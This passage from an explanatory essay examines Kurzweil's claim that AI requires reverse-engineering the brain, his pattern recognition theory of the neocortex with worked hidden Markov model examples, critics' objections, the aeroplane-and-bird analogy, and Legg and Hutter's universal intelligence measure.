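Kurzweil used stronger language when he had his own theory to defend. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) introduced his pattern recognition theory of mind (PRTM), according to which the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million similar pattern recognisers. In a Q&A he wrote for the book's website, he asked himself how we would obtain the algorithms of human intelligence. He answered, "By reverse-engineering the human brain", and mentioned no other way.

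The most explicit claim of necessity in these texts is in *How to Make a Mind* (2013), a magazine extract from Kurzweil's book, where he wrote that self-organising methods like the PRTM "are needed" to understand the elaborate and ambiguous hierarchies of the real world, including human language.

The claim concerns a whole class of methods, not only the PRTM. Kurzweil used "self-organising" to describe methods that adjust their own rules as they learn from examples. In 2005 his examples included artificial neural networks, Markov models (which represent a sequence by the probabilities of moving from one state to the next) and genetic algorithms (which search for solutions by imitating evolution). The claim therefore excludes language systems whose rules programmers write entirely by hand, but it does not exclude transformers.

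The context supports this reading, because Kurzweil was comparing two systems that were not copies of the brain. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, acquired its knowledge by reading about 200 million pages. Wolfram|Alpha uses 15 million lines of code to compute answers from data that its staff have checked by hand. Kurzweil thought that a machine needed learning like Watson's to cope with language, but that ideally it would have Wolfram|Alpha's approach as well. He described the combination as essentially "a human with a computer".

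Kurzweil's own career also makes it harder to argue that engineers must start from the brain. He wrote that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to hierarchical hidden Markov models, which he had helped to pioneer a couple of decades earlier. These are probabilistic models of sequences in which each hidden state can itself be a smaller model of the same kind. If he was right about the neocortex, engineers had found something close to its method before neuroscientists had shown that the brain used it. Hassabis and colleagues would count the resemblance in the method's favour, but it would also mean that at least one group had found the method without reverse-engineering the brain.

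Kurzweil qualified the sufficiency claim too. He expected engineers to build an artificial neocortex with the full range and flexibility of the human one, but said that even a perfect emulation, with all 300 million recognisers, would do nothing useful without an education. He thought a machine could be educated much faster than a child, and gave the example of his early speech recognition systems, which processed many thousands of hours of recorded speech in an hour or two.

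### Where his machine would differ from the brain

Kurzweil planned to depart from the brain's design in many ways. The extract from his 2012 book describes a machine with a hierarchical pattern recogniser at its centre and several additions that no brain has.

Kurzweil proposed a critical-thinking module that would continually check the ideas stored in the system for contradictions. When it found one, it would search its own memory and the published literature for a way to resolve it. It might conclude that one of the ideas was wrong, or find a more general idea that explained both and store that as a new pattern. Kurzweil argued that people can comfortably hold inconsistent beliefs because their brains have no such module. In 2005 he had viewed this trait more favourably, writing that conflicting ideas lead to better results and that people thrive on them.

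Another module would keep track of open questions in every discipline and look for answers in unrelated ones. Kurzweil illustrated the idea with gas molecules, which move at random but almost all leave an open beaker eventually. He thought this helped explain how evolution, which also has no direction, could produce more complex and intelligent animals.

He would also remove a limit on structured thought. By his estimate, a person without paper or a computer can work through only about four lists at a time, such as lists of the conditions a solution has to meet. He saw no reason for an artificial neocortex to have the same limit. He would also give it exact databases and reliable implementations of known algorithms, like those in Wolfram|Alpha.

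The change Kurzweil returned to most often was making learned skills copyable. A person who learns French cannot transfer the skill to others, who must learn it just as slowly. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then load the finished patterns in seconds. He wanted every digital neocortex to share what it learned in this way, and he planned to start new ones with networks already trained to recognise speech, print and the structure of language.

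The machine could also be much larger than a brain. In an interview for Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil imagined using a billion or ten billion pattern recognisers for a few seconds during a complicated search. He argued that extra neocortex had made language, art and science possible when *Homo sapiens* evolved, and he expected a further increase to produce another leap. He was extrapolating from a single case, and even there the effect of a larger neocortex is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed.

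Finally, the machine's goals would come from its designers. Kurzweil wrote that human goals start from centres of pleasure and fear in the older parts of the brain, and that the neocortex redirects them. An artificial brain could have a different purpose, such as answering quiz questions or contributing to a better world. He admitted that the second purpose raises the question of what counts as better and for whom, and suggested the golden rule as a starting point for the machine's moral education. Like Hawkins, he saw no need to reproduce the older drives. Byrnes considered choosing what replaces them to be one of the most important decisions in the design.

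These departures show that Kurzweil did not want a faithful copy of the brain. But nearly all of them are additions to a hierarchical learner that he modelled on the neocortex, so they don't show that he considered the brain's organisation dispensable. People already have weaker versions of most of these additions when they use libraries and computers or work with colleagues.

### Deep learning as a new neocortex

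By the time Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), language models could write essays and pass bar exams. In 2005 he had expected that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s and would supply methods for building such machines, but the machines arrived before the brain models. In his introduction he attributed AI's breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data, and stressed the falling price of computing, but did not credit brain scanning. He calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after adjusting for inflation.

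In the book's second chapter, Kurzweil presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex. In his view, the neocortex is powerful because it is flexible and builds abstract ideas out of simpler ones through many levels. Hand-written rules were too rigid to do this, and many-layered networks could do it only once computing became cheap enough to train them.

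The likeness is in function and, to some extent, procedure, which is much looser than what Kurzweil had in mind in 2005, when he expected engineers to take algorithms from detailed models of particular brain regions. He can fairly say that the success of deep learning supports what he wrote in 2012, since the systems that mastered language turned out to be self-organising. That prediction could have failed, because a system of hand-written rules might have mastered language first. But the success of deep learning gives little support to the idea that engineers had to study the brain. On this account, a many-layered network counts as a new neocortex wherever its designers got their ideas, and some of the most important ideas, including backpropagation and attention, did not come from studying the brain.

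Kurzweil also predicts that people will eventually add layers of virtual neurons to their own brains through a connection to the cloud. An artificial neocortex would be useful for this however engineers first reach general AI, since it would presumably help if the new layers worked like the brain's existing ones.

### Brain modelling as a proof of possibility

Even if Kurzweil never thought that copying the brain was the only way to build AI, he may have written about it so much because he used it as an existence proof. An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to at least one way to do it. People have general intelligence, and their brains are physical systems. If engineers could model a brain well enough, they would have a machine with general intelligence, even if every other approach failed. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter on the brain opens with several quotations, including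 one in which the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg calls the brain "an existence proof" that matter can produce a mind, but also a messy product of evolution.

This kind of argument needs only the sufficiency claim. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a response to Kurzweil's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Kurzweil had done an excellent job of working out one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first arrives through emulation of the human brain. He also described another plausible scenario, in which the first such AI is not humanlike and develops in virtual worlds. "Emulation" is a slightly misleading word for Kurzweil's proposal, because he expected engineers to simplify and change a great deal.

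Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, gives more direct evidence for the existence-proof reading in a comment under his May 2008 blog post *A Premature Word on AI*. He recalls asking Kurzweil why he kept talking about modelling the human brain. Kurzweil answered, in effect, that this way nobody would have to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that doing it without understanding would always be the hardest way. Kurzweil then said that people would not believe anyone could understand intelligence, so he talked about brain modelling because it clearly showed that AI was possible. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario the public finds easiest to accept is not necessarily what will happen.

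This is Yudkowsky's paraphrase, from memory, of a private conversation with Kurzweil, and he used it to argue against brain modelling. The first answer he recalled conflicts with *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil insists that copying a brain without understanding it would probably fail. The second answer fits the published record better, because Kurzweil had offered brain reverse-engineering to Lanier as a reply to doubts about whether intelligent software was achievable.

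Even if Yudkowsky remembered the conversation accurately, persuading the public cannot have been Kurzweil's only reason. He later wrote a book about how the neocortex works and proposed building a machine on the same principles. He seems to have believed that the brain proves AI is possible and that its methods are good ones to use. Neither belief implies that every general intelligence must be organised like a brain.

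## Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind

The pattern recognition theory of mind (PRTM) describes the neocortex as hundreds of millions of copies of one small circuit. Each copy learns to recognise one pattern, and the patterns at one level combine to form those at the next. According to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, Kurzweil wrote a paper at 14 proposing that the brain is essentially a pattern recogniser, and then wrote a program that found patterns in music and used them to compose.

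### What one recogniser does

Wadhawan (2014), in *125. Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind*, summarises how a single recogniser works. The recogniser for the printed word APPLE receives input from recognisers for the letters A, P, P, L and E, each through its own branch, or dendrite. When it recognises the word, it fires a single output fibre, or axon, which Kurzweil calls the pattern's "name". The axon leads to recognisers for larger patterns that contain APPLE, such as familiar phrases. The APPLE recogniser relies on its connection to the recognisers for A instead of storing its own description of the letter, as do the recognisers for all other words containing an A.

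Kurzweil gave each input to a recogniser a weight for its importance, an expected size, and a figure for how much that size varies. In speech, size means duration. The vowel in "steep" usually lasts longer than the one in "step", so its length helps tell the two words apart. The recogniser combines its inputs into an estimate of the probability that its pattern is present, and fires if the estimate passes a threshold. It can therefore fire even when a letter is smudged or missing.

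In Kurzweil's theory, the neocortex stores every pattern, including a face, as a list of features that are themselves lists, rather than as a picture. A person's neocortex holds thousands of these lists for a loved one's face, covering different angles, expressions and lighting. This redundancy would help explain why people recognise faces in poor conditions, but it also uses up recognisers. Kurzweil told Fortune that adults have already filled their neocortex and have to forget things to learn anything substantial.

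### From strokes to ideas

In a 2014 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil began with modules that respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. When they detect one, they pass a high probability to the next level, where a module may recognise the whole letter and send its output to a level that recognises "Apple". Other hierarchies process the sight of an apple and the sound of the word. Near the top, Kurzweil placed recognisers for qualities such as irony, beauty and humour.

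Signals also travel downwards. Once a reader has seen A, P, P and L, the APPLE recogniser sends a signal that lowers the threshold of the E recogniser, so even a faint or incomplete E will make it fire. Inhibitory signals raise the thresholds of recognisers for patterns that the context makes unlikely.

Genes supply the recognisers, and experience organises them into a hierarchy. When a combination of lower-level patterns keeps recurring and no recogniser yet responds to it, an unused one forms the connections needed to recognise it. Kurzweil thought that the wiring inside each recogniser stayed much the same throughout life, and that learning consisted of connecting recognisers to one another. The usual view, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, is instead that learning can change the synapses between any two neurons.

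Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013), a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, traces his modules to the neuroscientist Henry Markram's work. In 2011 Markram's group reported that neurons in the cortex of young rats form interconnected clusters of a few dozen cells, and suggested that experience combines these clusters instead of creating them. This gives some support to the idea of ready-made modules, but doesn't show that each cluster recognises one pattern.

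### Where the figure of 300 million comes from

Kurzweil said in the TED talk that he had "actually counted these modules", but the figure comes from multiplying rough estimates. According to Wadhawan, he took the human neocortex to have about 500,000 columns of about 60,000 neurons each, and assumed 100 neurons to a recogniser:

500,000 × 60,000 ÷ 100 = 300 million

Kurzweil's 300 million recognisers of 100 neurons each imply 30 billion neurons, which is probably too many. In *Neocortical neuron number in humans* (1997), Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated an average of 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men. Herculano-Houzel's 2009 paper on the human brain gives about 16 billion for the cerebral cortex. At 100 neurons each, these totals would allow 160 to 230 million recognisers. Hawkins's 150,000 columns of roughly 100,000 neurons each total 15 billion, which is close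 to the lower count.

Kurzweil's own estimate of the number of modules had also changed. In his 2010 letter answering PZ Myers, he spoke of about a billion. At 100 neurons each, a billion modules would need 100 billion neurons, more than the about 86 billion in the entire brain.

An error of a factor of two would not damage the theory much. The assumption of 100 neurons per recogniser is more important and harder to check. Kurzweil held that recognisers are interwoven and have no physical boundaries, so an anatomist could not simply count them under a microscope.

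### Hidden Markov models

Kurzweil thought hierarchical hidden Markov models (HHMMs) were close to the mathematics of the neocortex. They extend the ordinary hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of observations as the product of a process whose states are hidden. In speech recognition, the hidden states might be the successive sounds of a word, and the observations might be short slices of a recording.

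The model has three sets of probabilities. The starting probability πᵢ is the chance that the process begins in state i. The transition probability aᵢⱼ is the chance that it moves from state i to state j at the next step. The emission probability bⱼ(o) is the chance that state j produces observation o. The next state depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the state that produced it.

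To recognise a word, a program calculates how probable the recording would be under each word's model. Adding up every possible path through the states would take far too long: a model with 10 states and 100 observations has up to 10¹⁰⁰ paths. The forward recursion avoids this. Let αₜ(j) be the probability of having made the first t observations and being in state j at step t. Then

α₁(j) = πⱼ bⱼ(o₁)

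αₜ₊₁(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ(i) aᵢⱼ] bⱼ(oₜ₊₁)

The sum in brackets is the model's prediction before the next observation, and the last factor corrects it using that observation. Adding α over all states at the final step gives the probability of the whole recording. With 10 states and 100 observations, the full calculation takes about 10,000 multiplications.

In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can start a smaller model instead of producing a single observation. When the process enters the state for APPLE, it starts a model whose states are the letters, and each letter starts a smaller model that produces strokes. When the strokes are finished, control returns to the letter level, which moves on to the next letter. After the last letter, control returns to the word level. Speech engineers were already nesting sounds inside words in the 1980s, and Shai Fine, Yoram Singer and Naftali Tishby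 formally defined the general model in 1998.

Suppose a reader has made out APPL and the last letter is blurred. From the context, the model expects APPLE with probability 0.7 and APPLY with probability 0.3. The blurred mark itself looks slightly more like a Y: an E would produce such a mark with probability 0.4, and a Y with probability 0.6. The model multiplies each expectation by the matching likelihood and divides by the total:

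P(APPLE) = (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.61

The context changed the result, because without it the model would have favoured APPLY by 0.6 to 0.4. This shows precisely what Kurzweil meant by lowering a threshold. Without an expectation, E wins only if it explains the mark better than Y does, but with the expectation it needs to explain the mark only 0.43 times as well as Y does (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Here the ratio is 0.67.

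The theory does not match the mathematics exactly. The forward recursion uses the expectation once, but in Kurzweil's verbal account, APPLE makes the E recogniser more likely to fire, and that firing then counts as evidence for APPLE. Unless something corrects for this, the network counts the expectation twice, which in this example would raise the probability of APPLE to 0.78. Another difference is that an HHMM follows one chain of events at a time, with one active state at each level, whereas Kurzweil's recognisers all work in parallel.

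### The building plan

Kurzweil proposed to build a digital neocortex from a hierarchical hidden Markov model (HHMM) and to tune its design with a genetic algorithm. The HHMM would learn its probabilities from examples, as a person learns during a lifetime. The genetic algorithm would imitate evolution to choose the settings that must be fixed before learning starts, such as the numbers of levels and states. It would begin with many random combinations of settings, train a system with each, and discard the worst. It would then combine the settings of the better ones, make a few random changes, and repeat over many generations. Kurzweil had used this approach in speech recognition. He preferred it to artificial neural networks, although neural networks later produced machines fluent in language.

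The system would learn in stages. In the 2013 magazine extract, Kurzweil wrote that a hierarchical recogniser can learn only about two levels at a time, and preferably one, because each level needs a fairly stable one beneath it. The system would start with networks that could already read, then go through the same documents repeatedly, picking up more abstract ideas each time, as people do when they reread a difficult book. Kurzweil wanted several copies of common patterns to make recognition reliable, and rules to stop the copies from using too much memory.

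An interviewer for Scientific American asked Kurzweil how a machine without eyes or limbs could acquire ideas that people form through their bodies. Kurzweil accepted that this was a limitation, but replied that people can also think about abstract concepts removed from bodily experience, and that a machine able to hear, speak and display text has a limited body of its own.

Kurzweil also admitted that AI had not yet matched an important ability of the brain, which is to build the hierarchy itself. Most HHMMs, he wrote, have a fairly fixed pattern of connections. Discovering a structure is much harder than adjusting the probabilities in a given one, and in his theory the neocortex has to discover it.

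### The evidence Kurzweil offered

Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* opens its case with thought experiments. Garfinkel's (2013) *Washington Post* review, which has the same title, describes the best known. Most people can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to recite it backwards, and Kurzweil concluded that the brain stores memories as ordered sequences. The exercise supports that conclusion for the alphabet, which people learn by reciting it in order. It gives no evidence of a hierarchy, because a simple chain in which each letter prompts the next would produce the same difficulty.

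Kurzweil could have drawn on better evidence from psychology. In *Structure and Process in Alphabetic Retrieval* (1983), David Klahr, William Chase and Eugene Lovelace showed people a letter and timed how long they took to name the one after or before it. The times rose and fell along the alphabet in a pattern that suggested a hierarchy with only two levels, in which people first find a group of letters, often a phrase of the alphabet song, and then search within it.

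Kurzweil's second argument, like Hawkins's, started from Mountcastle's observation that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere. He also cited a 2012 brain-scanning study in which Van Wedeen and colleagues reported that the fibres connecting brain regions cross in a regular grid. Other specialists argued that the grid was largely a product of the scanning method. Even a real grid would only show that the wiring is orderly. As the psychologist Marcus objected in *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012), the important question is what the structure does.

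The third and strongest argument came from people born blind, whose primary visual cortex takes part in language. Amir Amedi and colleagues reported in 2004 that magnetic pulses aimed at the back of the head caused blind volunteers to make mistakes when they had to think of a verb to go with a noun. Sighted volunteers had no such trouble, so this region apparently contributes to the task in blind people. The finding suggests that a patch of cortex is not committed to one sense from birth. It does not show whether the patch uses the same procedure for language as it would have used for sight, or whether that procedure resembles an HHMM.

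Kurzweil also cited the success of his own technology as evidence for his theory. Marcus quotes him as writing that there must be "an essential mathematical equivalence" between the biology and the AI systems, since otherwise the systems would not work so well. But two different methods can solve the same problem. Wadhawan similarly treats IBM's Watson as proof of the theory, although Watson combined hundreds of subsystems, many of which used symbolic logic.

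### Marcus on novelty and performance

Marcus, reviewing the book for *The New Yorker*, argued that only the theory's name was new. Its hierarchy of strokes, letters and words resembles the layers of Fukushima's neocognitron, and the theory as a whole is even closer to Hawkins's earlier theory of the cortex. Kurzweil said his theory differed from Hawkins's mainly in using parameters for the size of each input, but this did not impress Marcus.

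The charge is fair, and the precedents go back further. Oliver Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) described simple units, which he called demons, that looked for features of a letter and "shouted" to the demons above them. In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a computer model of reading with levels for strokes, letters and words, in which active words strengthened the activation of the letters in them. But an unoriginal theory can still be right, so this criticism mostly concerns the book's claim to have revealed a secret.

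A more serious weakness was that Kurzweil had not built a working model of his theory and compared its behaviour with people's. McClelland and Rumelhart had done this for reading. Experiments had shown that people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than alone, even when they must choose between two letters that would both complete a word, such as D and K after WOR. McClelland and Rumelhart's model reproduced this effect through feedback from words to letters. Kurzweil can therefore cite evidence for feedback, an important part of his theory, but the effect was already known when he proposed it.

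Bertrand du Castel later came closer to a working version. In *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind* (2015), he replaced the HHMMs with probabilistic grammars that can produce actions as well as recognise patterns, and wrote a prototype program. He left the comparison with real minds and brains to future work.

Marcus also argued that engineers had already tried hierarchical pattern recognisers and found them poor at everything except narrow tasks such as reading postcodes. His main example was a Google network that learned from ten million YouTube videos to detect cats and faces but scored only 15.8% when it had to sort images into 20,000 categories. That was still far better than guessing, which would have scored 0.005%, and the network's designers reported a 70% improvement on the previous best result. Within months of that network's debut, other many-layered networks were improving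 quickly at recognising images, and their successors now handle language well. Marcus was wrong about hierarchical learning in general, but he may still have been right about Kurzweil's version, because the successful networks did not use HHMMs tuned by genetic algorithms.

His complaint that the theory is too general has held up better. Rodents presumably recognise patterns in hierarchies too, but they do not talk, and the theory explains the difference only by the amount of neocortex. It also does not explain why people struggle with self-control or tip at restaurants they will never visit again.

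### McGinn on perception and homunculi

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected in *The New York Review of Books* that recognising patterns belongs to perception, and that much of the mind is not perception, including emotion, imagination, reasoning, intention, pain and mood. In the extract from his review in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, he also noted how closely the theory matched Kurzweil's inventions, which recognised printed letters and spoken words.

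Kurzweil's best answer is that the same hierarchy can run in both directions. A hidden Markov model that recognises a word can also generate it, by choosing states and outputs according to its probabilities. Kurzweil held that the neocortex stores procedures and actions as patterns too, so he could explain speaking, planning and imagining as the activation of patterns from the top down. This answer is weaker for pain and mood. Kurzweil attributed basic drives to the older parts of the brain, so his theory covers the neocortex and not the whole mind. Yet he told Fortune that emotional intelligence was where people still had an edge over machines, so a theory of human thought should explain it more fully.

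McGinn's second objection was to describing parts of the brain as if they were people, or homunculi. Piippo (2013), in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*, quotes his argument that a neuron does not literally send a signal, but undergoes electrical and chemical changes that enable a person to have and use information. Kurzweil invited the criticism by writing that a recogniser in effect shouts that it has seen an apple, and by telling his TED audience that modules "get very excited" about crossbars.

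Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, disagreed with McGinn in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 2013. He wrote that groups of neurons do recognise and understand things, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that wings enable a bird to fly but do not fly themselves.

Most of Kurzweil's theory could survive even if he lost this argument. He could say that a circuit fires when its weighted inputs pass a threshold, and that firing in a higher circuit lowers the threshold of a lower one. This description doesn't require the circuit to understand anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that homunculi are harmless in a theory if each is much less intelligent than the whole and the simplest are so simple that a machine could replace them. A crossbar detector meets these conditions. McGinn's objection is stronger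 against the claim that such circuits explain conscious thought, because a description of thresholds leaves out what it is like to recognise an apple.

### Garfinkel on testability

The PRTM makes some testable predictions, although Garfinkel, a writer and researcher on information technology, said that it "is not a theory because it can't be tested". It predicts that context affects the perception of letters and that one area of cortex sometimes takes over the work of a damaged one, but rival theories predict the same. Its distinctive claims are that recognisers have about 100 neurons, that each handles one pattern, and that learning changes the connections between recognisers but not those inside them. Researchers could test these claims by tracking the synapses of many neighbouring neurons while an animal learns, but Kurzweil would first have to say how to tell where one recogniser ends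 and the next begins.

Garfinkel wrote that the way to create a mind is to build something that can learn and then give it things to learn, which he thought was hardly a secret. He also reported that many of Kurzweil's detractors expected the brain to have more than the one algorithm Kurzweil described, and he left the question to be settled in the coming decades.

### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

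Kurzweil told Fortune that the neocortex "all runs the same algorithm", and acknowledged that this went against the spirit of much neuroscience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected sharply in a *Science* review of Kurzweil's book, quoted at length in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*. Koch wrote that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, each with its own shape, signals and active genes, and not of identical Lego blocks. He added that Kurzweil had overlooked the contribution of the basal ganglia to thought. If Koch was right about this, even a perfect account of the neocortex would leave out part of how people think.

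Later work partly supports both men. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), by Jorstad, Close and colleagues, compared gene activity in single cells from eight areas of the human cortex. It found the same 24 broad classes of cell almost everywhere, which suggests a common plan. But the proportions differed considerably between areas, and the primary visual cortex had specialised cells of its own. *The neocortical circuit* (2015), Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd's review of mostly rodent research, had similarly proposed that cortical areas are variations on one inherited circuit, much as an animal's limbs are variations on one inherited limb.

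Recordings of brain activity also give mixed evidence. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across the primate cortex* (Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues, 2024) reported that fast rhythms were strongest in the upper layers and slower ones in the deep layers in all 14 areas of monkey cortex examined. Another group disputed how general the pattern is.

The most popular candidate for a common algorithm is predictive coding, in which each area predicts the activity of the area below and receives back only the errors. It shares Kurzweil's emphasis on downward prediction but does not use his recognisers. Jacob Westerberg and colleagues tested it in a 2024 preprint by showing mice and monkeys sequences of images that sometimes ended unexpectedly. If every area computed prediction errors, neurons in the early visual areas should have responded strongly to the unexpected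 endings, but the researchers found such responses mainly in higher areas. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, though one task cannot rule out other kinds of prediction.

The evidence from blind people has also become less clear. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined classic cases, including blind people and the rewired ferrets that Hawkins cited. They argued that the brain was mostly strengthening abilities an area already had, not giving it a new function. If so, visual cortex may be able to help with language because some of its connections and computations suited the task from the start, not because any patch of cortex can take on any function.

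Part of the disagreement comes from the word "algorithm". Two areas of the neocortex could follow the same rule for changing their synapses and still learn very different procedures, just as one training method can produce both a chess network and a speech network. A common learning rule therefore remains plausible, and would be enough for much of what Hawkins and Kurzweil hoped to copy. Kurzweil's stronger claim, that one standard recogniser does the same job throughout the neocortex, has little direct support. Engineers could still use a single kind of recogniser throughout a machine, but its success would not show that the cortex works the same way.

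## The case that general AI need not resemble the brain

Many AI researchers reject the necessity claim, and their arguments don't depend on whether Kurzweil or Hawkins described the cortex correctly. They think a system is intelligent because of what it can achieve, and that engineers may be able to build one using methods evolution never used. Most accept that neuroscience can supply useful ideas, so they need not reject the shortest-route claim.

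### Aeroplanes and birds

The best-known argument is a comparison with flight. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning aerodynamics. Aeronautical engineers, they add, do not aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. Russell and Norvig use the comparison to explain why few researchers have tried to pass the Turing test, so it applies most directly to imitating human behaviour. They prefer to aim for a rational agent, which acts to get the best expected outcome by whatever means.

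In *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, Robitzski (2017) reports that LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said on a panel that engineers can take inspiration from biology but should not just copy it, because retracing evolution would be very difficult. Robitzski adds that brains, unlike machines, have to assemble themselves in the womb and repair themselves throughout life. His historical example of copying biology is the French engineer Clément Ader, who built steam-powered aircraft with bat-like wings. Robitzski credits Ader with a flight of several hundred metres, but most historians accept only an uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres in 1890.

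Yudkowsky took the comparison further in a November 2008 blog post, *Failure by Analogy*. He argued that the Wright brothers could calculate that their aircraft would fly without mentioning its likeness to a bird, and that it would have flown just as high if birds had never existed. He suggested that people who expect a machine to be intelligent because it resembles a brain should explain what intelligence is, and why the machine will have it, without pointing to a human. The Wrights could have given the equivalent explanation for flight by describing how a moving wing pushes air downwards.

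In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that artificial neural networks resemble biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. These networks have since done much better than his tone suggested they would. But their success does not refute his stated point, which was that resembling the brain is no reason to expect a design to work.

The same formula gives the lift on the wings of a gliding gull and an airliner. It is L = ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing's area and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. Advocates of brain-based AI can reply that engineers should look for similarly general principles in the brain and ignore the incidental biological details. Kurzweil said something close to this when he compared reverse-engineering the brain to aviation.

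The history of flight only partly supports this reply. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their own aircraft by twisting its wings. But Orville later said he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, which is easy to see only once you know how it is done. Flight does not require wings, either. A balloon carried two men over Paris in 1783, 120 years before the Wrights' first powered flight. It flew because it weighed less than the air it displaced, which is not how any bird flies.

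Intelligence may also have more than one underlying principle, but we cannot learn whether it does from the history of flight. The argument from flight is an analogy, so Yudkowsky's warning about analogies applies to it. It does show that a feature shared by every known example may still be unnecessary.

The comparison also doesn't identify which features of the brain AI could do without, as aircraft do without feathers. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary debate about flying machines. The sceptics point out that birds flap while the machines have propellers, and that real wings may depend on tiny eddies that the bird senses and corrects. People make similar complaints about artificial networks today, such as that the networks do not grow new neurons or reorganise themselves after damage. The sceptics were right about the differences,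 but the differences did not prevent flight, and engineers could find that out only by building aircraft.

### Copying without understanding

Yudkowsky's other objection to modelling the brain, which he recalled putting to Kurzweil, was that copying without understanding is always the hardest way. In the same 2008 comment, he challenged readers to name one case in history, and then a second, where people had reverse-engineered a system by duplicating its lowest level without understanding how the higher levels worked. He also asked whether either case was important. He reasoned that people who model a system also come to understand it more abstractly, so by the time they make real progress, they know enough not to copy nature exactly. His example was walking robots, whose designers do not duplicate human nerves, muscles and bones.

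This objection barely weakens Kurzweil's published plan, since he also wanted to understand the brain first. It is a bigger problem for people like Hanson, who expect emulation to come before understanding.

One commenter on *Failure by Analogy* replied that a precise enough simulation of a bird would fly in simulated air, so a precise enough simulation of a brain should be intelligent. Another agreed that researchers willing to run and debug flawed copies of people would eventually succeed, but said the question was whether another method would succeed first. The simulated bird is a good argument that copying the brain would be enough to produce intelligence, but it does not support the claim that general AI must resemble the brain.

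Biologists have since come close to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute made a copy of a bacterium's genome, about a million letters long, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. A stripped-down version from 2016 had 473 genes, and the team did not know what 149 of them did. But they still needed a living cell to read the genome. The simulated fly of 2026, which ran on a copied wiring diagram, is another partial example, although its makers had to write the rules that turned nerve signals into steps. Both cases are far simpler than a human mind, but they make it harder to claim that low-level copying never works.

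Language models also weaken Yudkowsky's argument that it is folly to try to bypass the hard problems of intelligence instead of solving them. Their designers understood the training method, but they had no general theory of intelligence and still cannot explain much of what happens inside the finished networks. So engineers have made a great deal of progress without copying the brain or understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument was one of his reasons for rejecting brain modelling, but this progress supports his view that AI does not have to follow the brain.

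John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, also thought that AI lacked ideas. In his response to Kurzweil on the website Edge (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002, *Ray Kurzweil: The Singularity*), he agreed that human-level AI would arrive but objected to putting a date on it. He thought it required fundamental conceptual advances that might take five years or 500, and he was disappointed that Kurzweil made predictions without working on the technical problems. His reply does not mention copying the brain, and a conceptual advance could come from neuroscience. He was clearer about whether AI must imitate people in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He wrote there that most AI research studies the problems the world presents to intelligence rather than studying people or animals, and that researchers are free to use methods not seen in people.

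### Universal intelligence and AIXI

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

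They described every task as an exchange of signals. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. An agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that has a computable description and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. By this measure, an agent is intelligent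 if it does well across all computable tasks, with simple tasks counting the most.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because it could do only one complicated thing. An agent that kept a table of which actions had brought rewards after each observation would score higher, since it would gain a little reward in almost every environment. Planning raises the score further. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward at each step, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

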